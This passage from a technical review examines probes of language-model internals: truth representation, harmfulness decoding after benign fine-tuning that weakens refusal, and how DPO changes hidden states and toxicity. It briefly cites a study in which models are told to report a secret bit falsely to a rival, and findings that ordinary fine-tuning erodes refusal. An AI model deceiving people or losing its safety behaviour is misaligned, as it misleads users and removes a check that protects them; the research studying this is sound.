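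Refitting is also risky, because the new probe may learn a different distinction. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, had models report a secret bit, 0 or 1, truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With an ally, the true bit and the expected answer are the same, so a probe fitted on those trials could be tracking either. For one wording of the instructions to Llama-3.1-8B, a refitted probe and a frozen one were both perfect on ally trials, but on rival trials the refitted probe had an AUC of 0.080 for the true bit and the frozen one had 0.986. An AUC near zero can therefore mean that the probe tracks the answer while the model still represents the true bit.

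The same ambiguity affects refusal. Most chat models refuse nearly all plainly harmful requests and answer nearly all ordinary ones, so a probe fitted on such requests may track either whether the request is harmful or whether the model will refuse it.

### Harmful requests after ordinary fine-tuning

*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, November 2026), the largest test of this kind, applied frozen probes to 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. These versions were made by supervised fine-tuning on ordinary data, such as general instructions and mathematics problems, rather than by preference training. In 84 of them, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points, the paper's threshold for weakened refusal.

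They fitted the probes on 432 harmful and 432 harmless requests and tested them on 288 of each. The probes read the activations at two positions, the last token of the request and the last token of the chat template, where the model is about to begin its answer. Dividing a probe's d' in the fine-tuned model by its d' in the original model gives the share of the separation that remains. These are the medians:

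| Probe or test requests | End of request, refusal weakened | End of request, refusal kept | Just before answer, refusal weakened | Just before answer, refusal kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen probe | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| Refitted probe | 1.03 | 1.02 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Frozen, pairs of equal length | 1.02 | 1.01 | 0.41 | 0.87 |
| Frozen, requests from other sources | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
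| Frozen probe for request length | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.72 |

At the end of the request, the frozen probe's separation was between 0.97 and 1.13 times its original value in all 138 versions, including one that complied with 92% of harmful requests. Just before the answer, separation shrank more in versions whose harmful compliance had risen more (rank correlation −0.87), but at the end of the request the two were barely related (0.16).

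Harmfulness therefore remained decodable when refusal weakened. Just before the answer, harmful requests had moved toward the harmless side, especially those that a model complied with, while harmless requests stayed where they were. This reduced the distance between the classes, which a pure criterion shift would have left unchanged. However, the AUC at this position never fell below 0.981, so a new threshold would still have separated the classes well. The original threshold missed a median of 39% of harmful requests when refusal had weakened. The refitted probes recovered part of the lost separation, so some of the information had moved to other directions.

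The results for pairs of equal length rule out request length as the explanation. But in the check on other sources, the separation at the end of the request fell to 0.84 of its original size where refusal had weakened. Even in the original models, the probes had an AUC of only 0.67 to 0.93 when the harmless requests were ones that look harmful. Part of the near-perfect separation in the main test evidently came from differences between the sources of the harmful and harmless requests.

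The two positions also seem to carry different information. On unfamiliar requests, the original models' probes just before the answer flagged 97% to 99% of harmful requests but also 47% to 83% of harmless look-alikes. Probes at the end of the request flagged only 27% to 51% of harmful requests and 1% to 6% of look-alikes. The later probe thus resembles a measure of the inclination to refuse, so its close correlation with refusal is less surprising.

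Cao and colleagues did not change the activations, so they can't tell whether the shift before the answer caused the extra compliance. The timing is compatible with a causal effect. An eighth of the way through training, the runs that ended with weakened refusal had lost half of their separation at this position, and compliance had risen by 9 of its eventual 22 points. *Represented but misread* found a similar pattern for judgments of authorship after post-training. Probe results at the text changed little, but some information was lost at the answer position.

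### The claim that DPO adds one direction

Raina and colleagues claim that DPO mainly adds one fixed vector to a model's hidden states, and they conclude from this that it changes the model's behaviour and not its beliefs.

Their derivation uses the same token scores as the earlier explanation of likelihood displacement. If the hidden state is $h$ and the chosen and rejected responses are single tokens with vectors $W_c$ and $W_r$, the log of the ratio between their probabilities is $\langle h, W_c - W_r \rangle$. The DPO loss then falls fastest if $h$ moves along

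$$-\nabla_h \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = \beta\,\sigma(-\text{reward margin})\,(W_c - W_r)$$

For a given pair of tokens, the prompt affects only the size of this step, not its direction. Raina and colleagues conclude that training pushes the hidden states for all prompts in roughly the same direction.

To test this, they compared the final-layer hidden states of Llama-2-7B before and after DPO on two preference datasets, OASST1 and Anthropic's HH. The shifts for most held-out prompts had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.96 with the average shift. In a singular value decomposition, which finds the main directions of a set of vectors, the second direction had less than a tenth of the strength of the first. Subtracting the average shift from the trained model's hidden states made it behave much as it had before DPO.

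The derivation is weaker than the measurements. Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026), in *MetaSteer*, point out that the derivation implies no common direction when the compared tokens vary. One preference pair may contrast "Yes" with "No" and another "Paris" with "London", and these differences can point in unrelated directions. The formula is also exact only at the first token where two responses differ, because after that the preceding text differs and so do the hidden states. Finally, DPO adjusts the model's weights, and an adjustment that lowers the loss need not move the hidden states along this gradient.

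The measurements are also consistent with changes that depend on the prompt. At a cosine similarity of 0.94, the part of a shift at right angles to the average is 34% as long as the whole shift. Raina and colleagues also write the shift as $\alpha(x)v^\star$, where $v^\star$ is the common direction and the size $\alpha(x)$ may vary with the prompt. For example, harmful requests might start 1.5 standard deviations above harmless ones along $v^\star$. If DPO moves harmful requests up by 2 standard deviations and harmless ones by 0.5, and the spread stays the same, d' along $v^\star$ doubles to 3, although every shift points the same way.

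These results also do not support the inference about belief. The reversal experiment measured preferences, rated quality, and toxicity, and it shows that the direction affects behaviour. Testing whether DPO changed what the model treats as true would require having the model judge the same statements before and after DPO.

### How DPO reduces toxicity

In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (EMNLP 2025), Yang, Sondej and colleagues examined the effects of DPO neuron by neuron. They trained four pretrained models to prefer non-toxic continuations and tested them on 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic ones. Each neuron adds its own vector to the activations, scaled by how active the neuron is. An earlier explanation was that DPO mainly reduces the activity of a few neurons whose vectors promote toxic words.

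To test it, Yang and colleagues took each model before DPO and set the 256 neurons most closely aligned with toxicity to their average activity after DPO. They also tried subtracting a single toxicity direction, taken from a probe, from the final-layer activations. The table gives the toxicity scores:

| Model | Before DPO | After DPO | Only toxic neurons changed | Only one direction subtracted |
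|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.310 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.335 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.350 |

The toxic neurons explain only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's effect. The rest came from small changes across most of the network's neurons. After DPO, 52% to 58% of neurons contributed less to toxicity, and nearly all the others contributed more. Changing only the neurons that contributed less reduced toxicity by at least 85% as much as DPO did, and in two models by more than DPO did. The larger reductions are unsurprising because this selection leaves out the neurons that contributed more to toxicity after DPO.

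The result refutes the idea that DPO acts through a few neurons, but it doesn't rule out a common direction, because many small contributions can add up to a single vector. Subtracting one direction achieved 50% to 94% of DPO's reduction in toxicity. A different direction might have achieved more, since this one came from a classifier of online comments rather than from the shift that DPO produced. All the test prompts were meant to provoke toxicity, so the experiment can't show whether the models got better at distinguishing risky prompts from harmless ones.

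Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Hidden-State Alignment*, switched off individual components, such as attention heads, and measured how this changed a model's preference for the desired behaviour. The same component could favour that behaviour on some inputs and oppose it on others. DPO changed these effects substantially and could weaken the opposing ones without always removing them. *Alignment is Localized* (2025) uses 80 preference pairs to trace preferences to a few middle layers of Llama 3.2 1B. However, it compares a pretrained model with an instruction-tuned one, which it describes as the product of supervised fine-tuning, so its result is not about DPO.

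### Why a constant shift can change discrimination

Suppose DPO added the same vector to the hidden state for every prompt. If the model computed its token scores directly from this state, the log-odds of "Yes" against "No" would change by the same amount each time, which is a pure criterion shift. The probabilities would still change unequally. Adding 2 nats to the log-odds raises a probability of 50% to 88%, but raises a probability of 0.7% to only about 5%. Unequal changes in the answer probabilities are therefore not enough to show that discrimination changed.

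Real models differ from this simple case. Refusals tend to begin with similar words, but helpful answers begin with many different ones. The same vector can favour refusal strongly over one of these opening words and weakly over another. Most models also rescale the hidden state before computing token scores, so a shift of a given size has less effect when the hidden state is larger.

A constant shift in an earlier layer can make a hidden distinction available to later layers. For example, a simplified neuron might pass on positive inputs and turn negative ones into zero. If its input is −1 for harmful requests and −3 for harmless ones, it outputs 0 for both. Adding 2 to every input changes the outputs to 1 and 0, so later layers can tell the two classes apart. A shift in the other direction can remove a distinction. As described earlier, distilling a steered model moved the criterion with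 little change in d', but a constant shift doesn't guarantee that result.

### What would count as new discrimination

A model's only information about a request comes from the prompt and from what it learned in training. New discrimination inside the model therefore means training has made a distinction easier to decode. The clearest evidence would be a higher d' from a probe refitted at the later checkpoint, with the same requests and the same amount of fitting data used at both checkpoints. The test requests should come from unfamiliar sources and include harmful and harmless ones that contain the same alarming words. Otherwise, the probe may only have become better at detecting surface cues.

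Behaviour then shows whether the distinction reaches the answers:

| Refitted probe at the request | d' of the model's answers | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Better | Higher | The model represents the distinction more clearly and uses it |
| Better | Unchanged | The added information does not reach the answers |
| Unchanged | Higher | The model makes better use of what it already represented |
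| Unchanged | Unchanged, but c moves | The criterion has shifted |
| Unchanged | Lower | The readout has got worse |

An unchanged probe supports these explanations only if it had room to improve and the test was precise enough to detect a change.

In the earlier recall task, probe accuracy in OLMo 2 7B rose from 0.787 to 0.953 at SFT, when most of the errors disappeared, and then levelled off through DPO. The rise at SFT fits the first row, and there is no sign of a further gain from preference training. DPO may matter more for how a model uses its internal states. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) steered OLMo 2 32B along a direction for positive or negative states and measured the effect on its choices. The effect increased sharply at the DPO stage, whether the direction came from the final model or from each checkpoint. Valence expressed in the text also had more influence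 from that stage on, so the change was not specific to hidden states.

Small changes are hard to detect with a near-perfect probe. If d' falls from 6 to 4, the AUC drops only from 1.000 to 0.998. Cao and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing d' directly, but d' is an average over all requests, and most of their requests were easy to classify.

Suppose a probe ranks 98% of harmful requests above every harmless one and the remaining 2% no better than chance, which gives an AUC of 0.990. If training raised the accuracy on those difficult requests from 50% to 80%, the AUC would rise only to 0.996. In a test with 288 harmful requests, the whole gain would come from about six of them. Developers would most want preference training to improve discrimination on such borderline requests, so an evaluator needs a test set with many of them. Using harder requests from other sources, Cao and colleagues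 found a loss of discrimination at the end of the request that their main test had missed.
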